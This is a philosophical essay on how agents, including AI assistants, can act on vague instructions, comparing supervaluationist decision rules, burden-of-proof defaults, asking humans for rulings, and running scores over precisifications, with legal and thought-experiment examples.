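Allowing D is odd when the instruction was to help as many families as possible, since C helps one more on either precisification. The rule is better suited to duties that set a minimum standard, such as "avoid serious harm" or "stay within the law". An action is then permissible on a given precisification if it breaches none of these duties on that precisification, and the agent does only what is permissible on all of them. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams mentions, but does not defend, a moral principle that would support this. Some people hold that if it is wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. This principle could be extended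 from risk to vagueness, so that if killing a person is wrong, so is doing anything that counts as killing a person on some precisification. An agent with many such duties may find that every available action, including inaction, breaches one of them on some precisification.

### Caprice and pairwise unanimity

Caprice requires much less. An agent may choose any option that is best on at least one precisification. Mahtani and Williams both credit the rule to Brian Weatherson. It was originally a rule for agents with unsettled beliefs, with a set of probability functions in place of the set of precisifications. In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Weatherson argues that all earlier proposals for such agents were incoherent and offers a more modest one. Isaac Levi had already required that an action be best on at least one function in the set, and then, roughly, that the agent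 pick the action with the best worst case from those that passed. That second step doesn't help with the grant, because A and B both have a worst case of 0, and the first step has already ruled out C, whose worst case is 4.

The argument for excluding C is that it is not the best project on p₁ or on p₂, so "C is not the best project" is supertrue. If the agent's instructions are to do what is best, choosing C definitely fails to follow them. According to Williams, decision rules of this kind commonly rest on the principle that an action is impermissible if it is impermissible on every precisification. Under Caprice, only such actions are impermissible.

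Supporters of pairwise unanimity reject the principle. They exclude D, because C is better than D on both precisifications, but they keep C. "Some project is better than C" is supertrue, but there is no project of which "this project is better than C" is supertrue, because A is worse than C on p₂ and B is worse than C on p₁. In the notation of the first section, where D is the operator "definitely" and not the project, Caprice excludes C because D∃y (y is better than C), and pairwise unanimity keeps it because it is not the case that ∃y D(y is better than C). The old argument about truths without true instances therefore has practical consequences here. If an auditor criticised the agent for choosing C, the agent could ask which project it should have chosen instead, and could answer any suggestion by pointing to a precisification on which that project would have helped nobody.

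Caprice looks worse if we improve C. Suppose C would let the support worker help nine families who are both poor and badly housed. Caprice would still forbid C and allow A and B. Few people who want a cautious agent would welcome this, because A and B might each be said to help no needy families at all.

The problem arises partly from applying a rule for beliefs to the meanings of words. Levi's sets of probability functions also contain every mixture of their members. On an even mixture of p₁ and p₂, A and B would each score 5 and the improved C would score 9, so C would be best on at least one function and Caprice would permit it. The original C would still fail, because on any mixture either A or B scores at least 5. But Williams points out that adding mixtures would be ad hoc when the set comes from vagueness. No way of making "needy" precise counts a family as half needy. Without mixtures,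 Caprice permits far fewer compromises.

Whether Caprice allows C also depends on which precisifications are on the list. Suppose we add a third, on which a family is needy only if it has both a low income and bad housing. A and B then score 0, C scores 4 and D scores 3. C is now best on one precisification, so Caprice allows it. Pairwise unanimity already allowed C and still excludes D. Adding precisifications can only expand the set of options that Caprice and pairwise unanimity allow, because a new one may favour an option that the others did not. It can only shrink the set that is best, or permissible, on every precisification. So whether someone who disputes the list has reason to argue for a longer one depends on which rule the agent follows.

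Bradley also prefers pairwise unanimity, which he calls maximality, and Caprice violates one of the conditions he thinks a reasonable rule should meet. If you would choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and from a menu of steak and chicken, then you should be willing to choose it when all three are offered. If A and C are the only projects, C is best on p₂, so Caprice allows it. If B and C are the only projects, C is best on p₁, so Caprice allows it. But Caprice forbids C when all three are available. Pairwise unanimity never violates the condition, because if no rival beats an option on every precisification when each rival is the only alternative, none does when all the rivals are available together.

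The idea behind pairwise unanimity, accepting only the comparisons on which every ranking in a set agrees, predates this debate. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, trace it back at least to the economist Amartya Sen in 1973. Their example is a university department choosing between two job candidates, one better at research and the other better at teaching. If the department accepts a range of trade-offs between research and teaching, one candidate is better overall only if he or she comes out ahead on every trade-off in the range. The rule also has a following among people trying to decide where charitable money will do the most good. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, presents it as a natural way to extend expected value maximisation to agents without exact probabilities.

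Options that survive this test need not be equally good. Bradley gives the analogy of a vegetarian who strikes every meat dish off a menu but may like some of the remaining dishes much more than others. In the grant example, A and B are not tied. If they were equally good, paying for an eleventh family under A would make A better than B. It doesn't, because A still helps nobody on p₂. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Williams discusses, noticed the same thing about hard choices between different kinds of value. Someone torn between giving to an arts charity and a homeless charity will still be torn if one of the gifts grows by a penny.

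One weakness of the definition in the table is that it requires the better option to be strictly better on every precisification. When the regulator made the company release either document b or document c, releasing b was better on p₂ but only equally good on p₁ and p₃, so pairwise unanimity, as the table defines it, doesn't exclude releasing c. Bradley uses a broader version, which excludes an option if another option is at least as good on every precisification and better on at least one. That version correctly excludes releasing c, and an agent seems to lose nothing by adopting it.

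### Indeterminately permissible

Caprice and pairwise unanimity both sort options into permissible and impermissible. Susanna Rinard argues that a theory of choice needn't do this. On the view that Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, defends:

- An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every member of the set.
- It is determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none.
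- If it is permissible on some members but not on others, it is indeterminate whether it is permissible.

"Determinately" here means "definitely". If only the best option is permissible on each precisification, C and D are determinately impermissible, and it is indeterminate whether A is permissible and whether B is.

Rinard developed the view in reply to Elga (2010), who argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that no acceptable rule of choice exists for someone whose degree of belief is a range instead of a single number. Permissive rules let such a person turn down, one after the other, two bets that together guarantee a profit, and strict rules make the person act as if the range were a single number. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, had already compared sets of probability functions with supervaluationism, treating each function like an admissible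 precisification. The 2015 paper applies the comparison to claims about what one may do, so "this action is permissible" can be indeterminate, just as "Herbert is bald" can.

Rinard's view divides the four projects in the same way as Caprice but describes A and B differently. An agent that follows Caprice and chooses A can say afterwards that its choice was permissible. On Rinard's view, the agent is not entitled to say that, and its critics are not entitled to say that the choice was impermissible.

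Mahtani explains the difference by distinguishing rules that use vague words from rules about those words. "Choose the project that helps the most needy families" uses the word "needy", so each precisification of the word gives a different precise rule. The verdict on A is indeterminate because those precise rules disagree. Mahtani calls a theory with rules of this sort the supervaluationist's simple decision theory. Caprice refers to the precisifications ("choose a project that is best on at least one of them"), so the vagueness of "needy" no longer makes its verdicts indeterminate. Another rule of this second kind is to choose the project whose lowest score across precisifications is highest, which would be C. Mahtani doesn't think adopting such rules is a large step for supervaluationists, since they already refer to precisifications when they explain why people decline to call a borderline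 object either red or not red.

Rinard's view has the advantage that it adds nothing to the agent's instructions. If the council said "needy" and the word doesn't settle the matter, then on this view it is indeterminate what the agent should do. But the agent still has to do something. Williams objects that telling someone it is indeterminate what to do is not advice, so in cases like these the view leaves us with the question we started with. The objection is fair insofar as Rinard's view can narrow the agent's choice to A or B but can't help the agent choose between them.

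Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, raises a different problem, using Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet against red than against blue. In each case they prefer the bet whose chances they know. But the first preference makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if red is less likely. No single probability function supports both preferences, so on Rinard's view it is determinately impermissible to have both. Bradley thinks a theory of unsettled belief should make sense of these preferences, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument against someone who calls them irrational.

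The council might likewise prefer C because those four families are needy however one makes "needy" precise. If we rank the options on each precisification separately and then compare the rankings, we can't count this in C's favour, because on p₁ alone C is just a project that helps four families when another would help ten. An agent that values settled outcomes for their own sake has to consider the precisifications together, as it does when it compares lowest scores.

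### The burden of proof

So far the agent has had several projects to compare. With a single yes-or-no question, such as whether to release a document, the rules become much simpler, but another choice appears. The company from the first section might give its assistant either of these rules:

- Release a document only if it is not confidential on every admissible precisification.
- Withhold a document only if it is confidential on every admissible precisification.

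The first rule releases only document a. The second releases a, b and c, because only d and e are confidential on all three precisifications. Both rules tell the assistant to act only on a unanimous verdict, but the first requires one for releasing a document and withholds by default, while the second requires one for withholding and releases by default. Using D for "definitely" again, the first releases x when D¬(x is confidential), and the second releases x when ¬D(x is confidential). The rules give different results for exactly the borderline documents, which are the only ones for which the company needed a rule.

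The rule "act only on supertruth" therefore doesn't determine whether an agent should be cautious or bold. Neither does the word "confidential". We have to put the burden of proof on one side, and our reasons for doing so must come from outside the theory of vagueness.

Criminal law has had such a rule for centuries. Under the rule of lenity, a court that cannot settle the meaning of a criminal statute must adopt the reading that favours the defendant. In supervaluationist terms, the court may convict only if the defendant's conduct was a crime on every admissible precisification, and its default action is to acquit. *United States v. Santos* (2008) is an example. Efrain Santos had run an illegal lottery in Indiana and used its takings to pay the winners and the people who collected the bets. A federal statute made it money laundering to use the "proceeds" of certain crimes in this way, but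 did not define the word. Santos was guilty if "proceeds" meant receipts but not if it meant profits, because he had spent the money on running the business. Four justices of the Supreme Court found that the word could have either meaning and held that the rule of lenity therefore required them to read it as "profits". A fifth agreed with the result on narrower grounds. In 2009 Congress amended the statute so that "proceeds" included gross receipts.

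By Fine's test, "proceeds" was arguably ambiguous rather than vague, since it had two meanings and the legislature could have said which it intended. Lenity does not depend on that distinction. Its usual justifications are that people should have fair warning of what will get them punished, and that legislatures, not judges, should create crimes. Both concern who should bear the burden of an unclear law, not what "proceeds" means. The state should bear it because it wrote the law and could have written it better. In contract law, courts read an unclear clause in an insurance policy against the insurer, which wrote it, for much the same reason.

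Courts do not apply lenity whenever two readings are possible. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a man "carries" a firearm if he has it in the locked glove compartment of his truck. It refused to apply lenity, reasoning that most statutes are ambiguous to some degree and that the rule is only for "grievous" ambiguity that survives all the ordinary methods of interpretation. Four justices dissented and would have applied it. So even though the prosecution bears the burden of proof, a good deal depends on how many readings the judges discard before they ask whether the remaining ones agree.

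A company choosing a default for its assistant should look for similar reasons. It can't take back a leaked document, but it can usually send a withheld one later, which favours withholding. But if an emergency ward requests a list of a patient's allergies, a delay may do harm that nobody can undo. The choice is harder still if the assistant also has a duty to disclose. Suppose a public body must not release confidential documents and must release all others on request. Releasing c then breaks the first duty on p₁ and p₂, and withholding it breaks the second on p₃, so neither default is safe on every precisification.

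A consistent default can also produce a pattern of behaviour that fits no precisification. This doesn't happen with the five documents, because they lie on one scale. Releasing only a is what p₁ requires, and withholding only d and e is what p₃ requires. In *Santos*, likewise, the lenient reading was the narrower one, since all profits are receipts. But suppose "confidential" had only two admissible precisifications, one covering commercial plans but not staff birthdays, and the other covering birthdays but not plans. An assistant that released only what was releasable on both would withhold the plans and the birthdays, although each precisification makes only one of them confidential. The company may well accept this for the sake of safety, but it should not describe the result as following the meaning of the word.

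### Testing the word or testing the conclusion

An agent can ask whether a vague word in its instructions definitely applies, or it can work out what the instructions require on each precisification and then check whether the conclusions agree. Williams gives an example in which these two methods produce different results. You told Mary at a party that you would vote for her as party president. You have since learned that Fred's policies are much better. You remember exactly what you said and how much you had drunk, but your words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. It is therefore indeterminate whether you promised. Suppose that you must keep your promises, and that you ought to vote for Fred if you didn't make one.

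There are at least three ways to state the duty, and each leads to a different conclusion:

| The duty to vote for Mary binds you if | Where you promised | Where you did not | "You ought to vote for Fred" |
|---|---|---|---|
| you promised | vote for Mary | vote for Fred | indeterminate |
| it is supertrue that you promised | vote for Fred | vote for Fred | supertrue |
| it is not superfalse that you promised | vote for Mary | vote for Mary | superfalse |

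If the duty is worded in the ordinary way, whether you promised varies across precisifications of "promise", and so does what you ought to do. If the duty itself mentions supertruth, whether you promised still varies, but what you ought to do is the same on every precisification. What you ought to do then depends, again, on the burden of proof. You may vote for Fred if the duty binds only when you definitely promised, but you must vote for Mary if it binds unless you definitely did not promise.

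Williams illustrates the general point with an imaginary bower bird, for which the value of an outcome is the number of blue things in it. The bird can peck right and create one blue object, or peck left and create two borderline blue ones. Pecking left adds 2 on one precisification and 0 on the other, while pecking right adds 1 on both, so it is indeterminate which is better. Suppose instead that value is the number of things of which it is *true* that they are blue. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the two borderline objects add nothing and the bird should definitely peck right. If one keeps Tarski's principle, the two ways of stating the value are equivalent. Williams concludes that anyone who accepts truth-value gaps has to choose between these ways of stating the value, and can't just assume that an unsettled word leads to an unsettled "ought". An agent's designers can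 avoid the dispute about truth by writing "definitely" into the instruction, which changes the instruction on any view of truth.

In the grant case, the families in A and B are not definitely needy. An agent that counts only the definitely needy therefore gives A and B a score of 0, C a score of 4 and D a score of 3, so it should choose C. If the agent instead tests the conclusion, "C is the best project" is superfalse and Caprice forbids choosing C. Both methods require unanimity and use the same facts and precisifications.

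Reading "definitely" into all of an agent's instructions does not always make it more cautious. The word shrinks whatever it covers, which can make the agent do too little or too much, depending on where the word stands in the sentence. "Help as many definitely needy families as you can" is narrower than the council's instruction, and an agent following it would give no weight to ten families who are short of money. "Never release definitely confidential documents" is looser than the company's instruction, because it allows the agent to release b and c.

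Applying the test to single words also discards penumbral connections, just as labelling each document separately did. Suppose a clinic's assistant may book appointments for any child or adult. If it tests the two words one at a time, it will turn away a seventeen-year-old who is a borderline case of both. Designers who test anything short of the conclusion should at least test the whole condition.

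Williams doesn't think that rewording can remove every unsettled "ought". When you choose between the arts charity and the homeless charity, the difficulty is how much one kind of good is worth in terms of the other, so there may be no word we could attach "definitely" to. "Definitely" also has borderline cases. "Permissible" seems to be vague too. Sorensen's example is the amount of blood one may take from a person without acting wrongly. It is hard to believe that a single drop makes the difference.

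For the cases that remain, Williams proposes that you may do anything that is not definitely impermissible. If the permissible options on each precisification are the best ones, this rule allows exactly what Caprice allows. He defends the rule by arguing that nobody who stays neutral about the unsettled question can then condemn you. To criticise you for voting for Fred, Mary would have to say that you promised, which is indeterminate. By the same reasoning, Fred's supporters couldn't criticise you for voting for Mary without saying that you hadn't promised.

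Williams tests such rules on two more cases. In both, you have definitely promised to bring the bower bird something blue. In the first, you have a blue spoon and a fork that is on the border between blue and green. Surely you should bring the spoon, but Williams's rule also allows the fork, because bringing it is not definitely impermissible. In the second, you have only the fork and a red knife. Surely you should bring the fork, but a rule that allowed only what is definitely permissible would forbid both. Williams keeps his rule and adds that a good person prefers the spoon, because choosing the fork is an unreliable way of keeping a promise even if it happens to succeed. Bradley's broader version of pairwise unanimity handles both cases without this addition. It excludes the fork in the first case because the spoon keeps the promise on every precisification and the fork only on some.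 It excludes the knife in the second because the fork keeps the promise on some precisifications and the knife on none.

Neither approach settles whether to vote for Mary or Fred, because each vote is better on one precisification. Williams thinks you then have to decide whether words like yours, spoken in that condition, count as a promise, and that your answer commits you on later occasions of the same kind. He admits this is uncomfortable. You will end up believing that you voted as you should have, while knowing that you could just as easily have decided the other way.

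## What an agent should do when precisifications disagree

A unanimity rule does not settle what to do when an action is right on some admissible precisifications and wrong on others. The agent still does something, even if it only waits. Its designers can tell it to leave things as they are, to ask someone, to guard against the worst outcome, or to pick a precisification and act on it. Some of these policies look sensible for a single choice but go wrong over a series of choices.

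### Doing nothing is an option too

Doing nothing can be definitely worse than acting, as keeping the council's money was worse than funding C. The bower bird in Williams's example can also choose not to peck, but pecking right would be better on both precisifications.

An agent can sometimes, but not always, avoid an unsettled question by declining to act. Williams shows this in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* with three more stories about the Cabinet. Alpha enters this machine and Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person.

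- A broker offers Alpha a holiday now, in return for hard labour by Omega later. This is a good bargain if Omega is Alpha and a vile one if Omega is somebody else. Alpha can turn it down and do no wrong on either precisification, at the cost of a holiday.
- Alpha will get the holiday regardless, but must say who does the labour. It can be Omega or a third person, Beta, and Omega would have to work twice as hard for twice as long. If Omega is Alpha, Omega should pay, having had the holiday. If not, Beta should, because Beta would suffer less. Neither answer is right on both precisifications.
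- Beta has an 80 per cent chance of dying on a railway line. Alpha can aim the Cabinet so that Omega lands on the points and diverts the train, which saves Beta but gives Omega a 90 per cent chance of dying. This is heroic if Omega is Alpha. Otherwise Alpha is moving a risk from one person to another and making it bigger. Leaving the Cabinet alone is permissible either way, but Beta will probably die.

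The assistant with the five documents can withhold document c without breaching any duty. A public body that must also release everything that is not confidential has no such default, because withholding c breaches that duty on any precisification that counts c as not confidential. Its assistant can delay answering a request for c, but if the law sets a deadline, a long enough delay is a refusal. Designers should therefore list the default action among the agent's options and score it on every precisification, as they do the other options.

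### Keeping to the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a default for agents who cannot rank their options. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, which he circulated in 1986, an agent has a set of probability functions and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher on every function in the set. The agent keeps to the status quo unless it prefers an alternative in this sense.

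The rule is easy to apply to the council's grant once precisifications replace probability functions. If the council has already promised the money to D, the agent should move it to C, which helps one more needy family on both precisifications. If the money has gone to A, the agent should leave it there, because A is better than any rival on p₁. This would be so even if C could help nine families. One clear merit of the rule is that it never leads an agent through a series of changes back to where it started, because if each change is better on every precisification, so is the whole series.

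The usual objection is that the rule favors the status quo, whatever it is. Two councils with the same instruction and the same families could end up permanently funding different projects, one A and the other B, because their clerks once filled in a form differently, even though the need is the same. Existing arrangements sometimes deserve protection, for instance when ten families have already been told to expect the money. But the agent can weigh those expectations like any other reason against changing projects, without a rule that protects every status quo, including the ones nobody relies on.

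It can also be unclear what the status quo is. Suppose the company's website publishes each document thirty days after filing unless someone stops it. Under Bewley's rule, the assistant should stop c from being published if the status quo is that c is unpublished, but should let it go out if the status quo is that the website runs on schedule. Somebody has to choose which description to use.

### Asking someone

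Asking a human is often the best default. The manager can rule on c, and her ruling then extends to other documents through their connections to c. But asking takes time, which an emergency ward waiting for a list of allergies may not have. The agent also has to notice that the precisifications disagree before it can ask.

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested how well language models recognise and resolve unclear instructions. A model rewrote descriptions of real software faults to leave out details. Coding agents then tried to fix the faults using the full description, only the vaguer one, or the vaguer one plus a simulated user who had read the full version and would answer questions. Being able to ask questions improved results on the vaguer descriptions by up to 74 per cent. But the models had trouble telling incomplete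 descriptions from complete ones, and they tended not to ask unless their prompt encouraged it.

Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang tested whether models can work out what to ask. Each problem in their *QuestBench* (2025) lacks one fact, and the model has to pick from a list the question that would supply it. The leading models at the time did well on school mathematics but picked the right question for only 40 to 50 per cent of logic and planning problems. They often picked the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given the missing fact.

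Those models are now old, and deployed agents do ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, the company's coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. An agent that asks often could still ask the wrong questions.

More importantly for vagueness, both experiments were about missing information. Vijayvargiya's simulated user had the full description and only had to pass it on, whereas a manager asked about a borderline document has no existing answer and has to decide. To test how an agent handles vagueness, researchers would need to give it all the facts about a borderline case, then check whether it asks for a ruling and applies that ruling to the other cases it settles.

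### Chang on hard choices

Ruth Chang thinks that many important decisions need this sort of human contribution, but she denies that vagueness is the reason. Her *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), a draft for a law school workshop, starts from choices like the one between the two charities, which a small improvement to one option doesn't settle. Missing information need not be the cause, since someone may be torn in this way between a jasmine tea and a rooibos even though she is the authority on how they taste to her. Chang calls such options "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. They differ greatly in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

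A person facing options on a par can commit to one by putting herself behind it. Chang holds that this gives the option new value and changes what she has reason to do later. She can instead drift, choosing an option for the reasons in its favour without standing behind it, and the options then remain on a par.

Chang proposes that AI systems should be able to report that a choice is hard, as well as choose the first option, choose the second, or toss a coin. Suppose a hiring system finds two leading candidates on a par. Arun is very productive but a poor team player, and Bing is less productive but creative and good with colleagues. The system sends both files to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, the system increases the weight of productivity by just enough to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight from then on. If the committee drifts towards Arun without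 committing, the system records the preference but doesn't change the weights.

The commitment has to be real, because if the committee tells the system that it has committed to productivity when it hasn't, the system will go on to rank candidates whom the committee would have found hard to separate, and will send the committee cases it would have found easy. For the same reason, Chang thinks that even a perfect prediction of what the committee would commit to can't replace the commitment itself. She accepts that this makes the system slower, and concludes that AI is less suitable for fields with many hard choices. The draft reports no trials of the idea. Kit Fine is supplying the mathematics, which represents approximate differences in value between options.

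Chang's main argument that hard choices are not cases of vagueness is that one may always settle a borderline case arbitrarily. We can toss a coin to decide whether an odd vehicle counts as a bus, but nobody should toss a coin over where to place a foster child. Williams defends the opposite view, that conflicts of value are cases of indeterminacy. He points out that Alpha's choices have the features Chang finds in hard choices, although the only thing unsettled is whether two people are the same person. A slightly better holiday would not settle whether to take the broker's offer, and Alpha would be uneasy after either decision. He thinks philosophers miss this because they study words like "red" and "bald", where little is at stake. This seems right, and it weakens the coin-toss argument, since few of us would be content to toss a coin over whether someone who may be a stranger is sent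 to do forced labour.

An agent's designers can use most of Chang's proposal whichever account is right. When an instruction is vague, the system can still flag the case, ask the manager for a ruling and apply it to later cases, though the system's prediction of what the manager would decide doesn't count as a ruling.

### The Cabinet and the buyback

Sometimes the agent has nobody to ask. In Williams's 2014 paper, a broker wants to know whether to invest before Alpha enters the Cabinet. Each outcome's score is the sum of what Alpha's life contains. His life up to the Cabinet counts for −100, surviving adds 100, riches add another 100, and a last party adds 10. Investing uses the money for the party, and Alpha enjoys the riches only if he survives.

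| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | +100 | −100 |
| **Reject** | +10 | −90 |
| **Invest, then sell back** | +5 | −95 |

On the first two lines alone, an agent that chooses the best worst case rejects the offer, since −90 is better than −100. It would still reject if the broker promised Omega a thousand times as much, because a bigger prize changes only the first column. Williams objects to this pattern. Alpha cares about a person's future exactly when that person is him. If no benefit to Omega could change his choice, he is acting as though Omega were definitely someone else. An agent that chose by the best case would make the opposite mistake and treat Omega as definitely Alpha. A company may accept its assistant treating every borderline document as confidential, but Alpha has no such reason to disregard someone who may be him.

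Caprice allows Alpha to do either, because each is best on one precisification. Williams wants more than permission, since an agent could follow Caprice and still reject every such offer out of habit. He adds a rule called Randomize, under which the agent chooses each option with probability equal to the share of precisifications that favour it. If the two options here have equal shares, Alpha invests with probability one half, and about half of a large group of Alpha's duplicates would invest.

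Like Caprice, the rule forbids compromises. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is still alive. An expensive treatment is best if he is alive, and no treatment is best if he is dead. Williams's theory forbids giving him a cheap, mediocre treatment, although a doctor who was merely uncertain whether he was alive might sensibly choose it.

Then the broker comes back and offers to return half the money Alpha invested if he agrees to cancel the contract. That would pay for a mediocre party, worth 5. Selling back improves the outcome from −100 to −95 if Omega is someone else, but worsens it from +100 to +5 if Omega is Alpha. Each option is again best on one precisification, so Caprice, applied to this choice alone, allows both, and under Randomize Alpha sells back with probability one half.

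A quarter of the duplicates will therefore invest and then sell back. They end with +5 or −95, when rejecting the first offer would have given them +10 or −90. They are worse off on both precisifications, although each step was permissible when they took it. Chang had noticed the same problem in hard choices. In the grant example, an agent might turn down a version of A that helps eleven families in favour of B, and then give up B for the original A, which helps only ten.

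The remedy is for the agent to keep a score, a list of precisifications that starts with every admissible one. Each time the agent acts, it removes those on which the act was not permissible, and its later acts must be best on at least one of those that remain. Investing was wrong if Omega is someone else, so Alpha removes that precisification when he invests. On the remaining one, selling back is a mistake, so he keeps his contract.

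Randomize works with the score if the agent recalculates the chances after each act. Suppose the public body's assistant gives p₁, p₂ and p₃ equal shares, and someone asks for c. Because c is confidential on p₁ and p₂, the assistant withholds it with a chance of two thirds. Withholding c rules out p₃. If someone then asks for b, which is confidential on p₁ and releasable on p₂, the assistant withholds it with a chance of one half. If the assistant had released c, only p₃ would remain, and it would have to release b. The overall chance of withholding b is therefore 2/3 × 1/2, or one third, the same as if b had been requested first. The assistant can never withhold b and release c. The running score preserves penumbral connections between decisions made at different times.

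### Elga's two bets

The running score resembles a proposal that Elga had already considered and rejected. His argument concerns an ordinary uncertain claim, H, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and two bets that a bookmaker offers one right after the other.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | lose $10 | win $15 |
| **Bet B** | win $15 | lose $10 |
| **Both bets** | win $5 | win $5 |

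You know in advance that both offers are coming, you will learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about money. Taking just one bet can make sense if you are confident about the weather, but refusing both leaves you with nothing when you could have had $5 for certain. Anyone with a single degree of belief in H will take at least one bet, because Bet A is worth taking if H is less than 60 per cent likely and Bet B if H is more than 40 per cent likely. Someone whose degree of belief is a range from 10 to 80 per cent may find each bet optional, and so refuse both.

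Bewley's rule fails this test, though it passed the last one. Neither bet is better than no bet across the whole range of probabilities, so the agent refuses A and then B. An agent who chooses the option with the best worst case, one bet at a time, also refuses both. Under either rule, the agent would accept the two bets as a package. Levi, whose rule also lets an agent refuse both, accepted this consequence because he thought an agent need not act on the same probabilities in two separate choices. Elga finds that incredible and concludes that a perfectly rational agent has a single degree of belief in each proposition.

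You could prevent the loss by keeping track of what your earlier choices imply. Refusing A makes sense only if H is at least 60 per cent likely, so once you refuse it, you drop every probability below 60 per cent from your range, and you must then accept B. Elga calls this "narrowing" and objects that it changes your beliefs without evidence. If you are so unsure about rain that you could reasonably wear either a waterproof poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho should not make you confident that it will rain.

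Elga also considers keeping your beliefs as they are and planning to make later choices fit earlier ones. Suppose one Sally has refused Bet A and is now considering Bet B, while another Sally was only ever offered Bet B. The second may refuse it. Accepting Bet B would have the same consequences for both, as would refusing it, and consequences are all that Sally cares about. Elga concludes that rationality can't require the first Sally to accept if it lets the second refuse. The same argument counts against rules that assess a whole sequence of choices.

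Williams has two replies. The first is that the score is only a record. Alpha's beliefs stay as unsettled as before, and the record helps him avoid a course of action that is definitely bad. This answers the poncho case but not Sally's, because she can ask why a record of her past choices should matter to her now.

On the other, bolder reply, Alpha makes up his mind that Omega is Alpha when he invests, and actually comes to believe it. Williams finds some evidence for the new belief. Alpha assumes that he acts rationally and sees that he has invested, so he can discard any precisification on which investing was irrational. This is a strange way to discover who one is, but narrowing is more reasonable for vagueness than for rain, because tomorrow's weather can prove the poncho-wearer wrong, while no discovery could show that Alpha was wrong about Omega.

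Elga's argument about Sally also has less force against the agents that companies and public bodies use, because it depends on her caring only about money. Past decisions matter for a public body's assistant. If the body has refused one person's request, it usually has a reason to refuse a similar request from the next person, because the two have a claim to equal treatment.

Sarah Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2015) offers an alternative. It compares someone with unsettled beliefs to someone in a moral dilemma, who may side with one value when she has to act and later change her mind. On Moss's view, an agent acts on the precise degree of belief she identifies with at the time, and she may switch to another without new evidence. If she sticks with one throughout, she will take at least one of Elga's bets. If she refuses A, changes her mind and refuses B, she has missed out on $5 but was not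 necessarily irrational. Similarly, an Alpha who invests and then sincerely comes to see Omega as a stranger may sell back, much as a person may forfeit a deposit on a house she no longer wants.

This describes how people live with hard decisions better than a score that can only shrink, but it is harder to use as a specification for a machine. If an assistant withholds c on Monday and releases it on Tuesday, it may have changed its mind or it may be erratic, and its managers need to know which. They could require it to announce any change, give a reason and apply the new policy to later cases, but they might then prefer to make the change themselves.

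### Being paid to wait

Elga put a further puzzle to Williams, about an agent that can postpone its choice. The broker offers Alpha a few extra dollars, worth 1, to decide in five minutes instead of now. Alpha could make the same choice later and be slightly better off. But he knows that he follows Randomize, so he expects to invest or reject with equal probability. If Omega is Alpha, waiting is worth half of 100 plus half of 10, plus 1, which is 56. If Omega is someone else, the same calculation gives −94.

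| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest now** | +100 | −100 |
| **Reject now** | +10 | −90 |
| **Wait, then randomise** | +56 | −94 |

Waiting is best on neither precisification, so Caprice forbids it.

One solution is to let Alpha choose a plan. "Wait, then invest" scores 101 if Omega is Alpha and −99 if not, while "wait, then reject" scores 11 and −89, so waiting is part of the best plan on both precisifications. This works for five minutes and one broker, but Williams points out that nobody can plan for every possible offer. He prefers to appeal again to Alpha's faith in his own rationality. If Omega is Alpha, it will be rational to invest in five minutes' time, so Alpha expects to invest and waiting scores 101. On the other precisification, he expects to reject and waiting scores −89. He should therefore wait. But to get this result, Alpha has to set aside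 his knowledge that he is as likely to invest as to reject.

This problem arises in practice when waiting is an agent's default action, because the value of waiting depends on what the agent will do afterwards. If a manager will have ruled on the case by then, waiting can be better on every precisification than acting now. If the agent will only pick arbitrarily later, it gains nothing by waiting unless someone pays it to wait.

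Suppose instead that the broker offers Alpha the extra dollars to let a coin decide now. The scores are again 56 and −94, but Alpha has no later choice to make, so Williams's theory forbids the coin. Alpha may pick an option at random but may not hand the choice to a coin, even though the outcomes have the same chances. Williams admits that this is puzzling, but defends it by pointing to the later buyback. Deciding to invest removes a precisification from the score and so protects Alpha from selling back at a loss, whereas tossing a coin favours neither precisification and removes neither.

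The distinction is hard to apply to a computer program, where choosing at random and calling a random number generator may be the same operation. A designer could get the same protection by recording the result of the toss as a ruling. Pairwise unanimity allows tossing the coin in any case, because neither investing nor rejecting is better on both precisifications than tossing it.

### What the remedy costs

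An agent with a running score lets its first arbitrary choice settle later ones, just as your decision about your words to Mary binds you on later occasions. For the public body, the first person to ask for c may determine what everyone else can see. If the assistant releases c, it has to release b as well, though releasing c was wrong on two of the three original precisifications. The meaning of "confidential" gives no reason to prefer the resulting line, and enough requests will give the word an exact boundary that nobody chose.

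People don't behave quite like this. Williams considers someone who goes through a series of colour patches from red to orange, saying whether each is red. With 99 borderline patches and 100 equally weighted places for the boundary, in his model she has a 99 in 100 chance of calling the first borderline patch red. If she has called the first 90 red, the chance for the next is still 9 in 10, though by then the patch is distinctly orange. That fits the pressure people feel to repeat their previous answer. But once they switch, people often go back and reclassify the last few patches, which the score doesn't allow. An agent could have a rule for reopening its early decisions, as courts have for overruling precedents, but it can't recall a document it has already sent.

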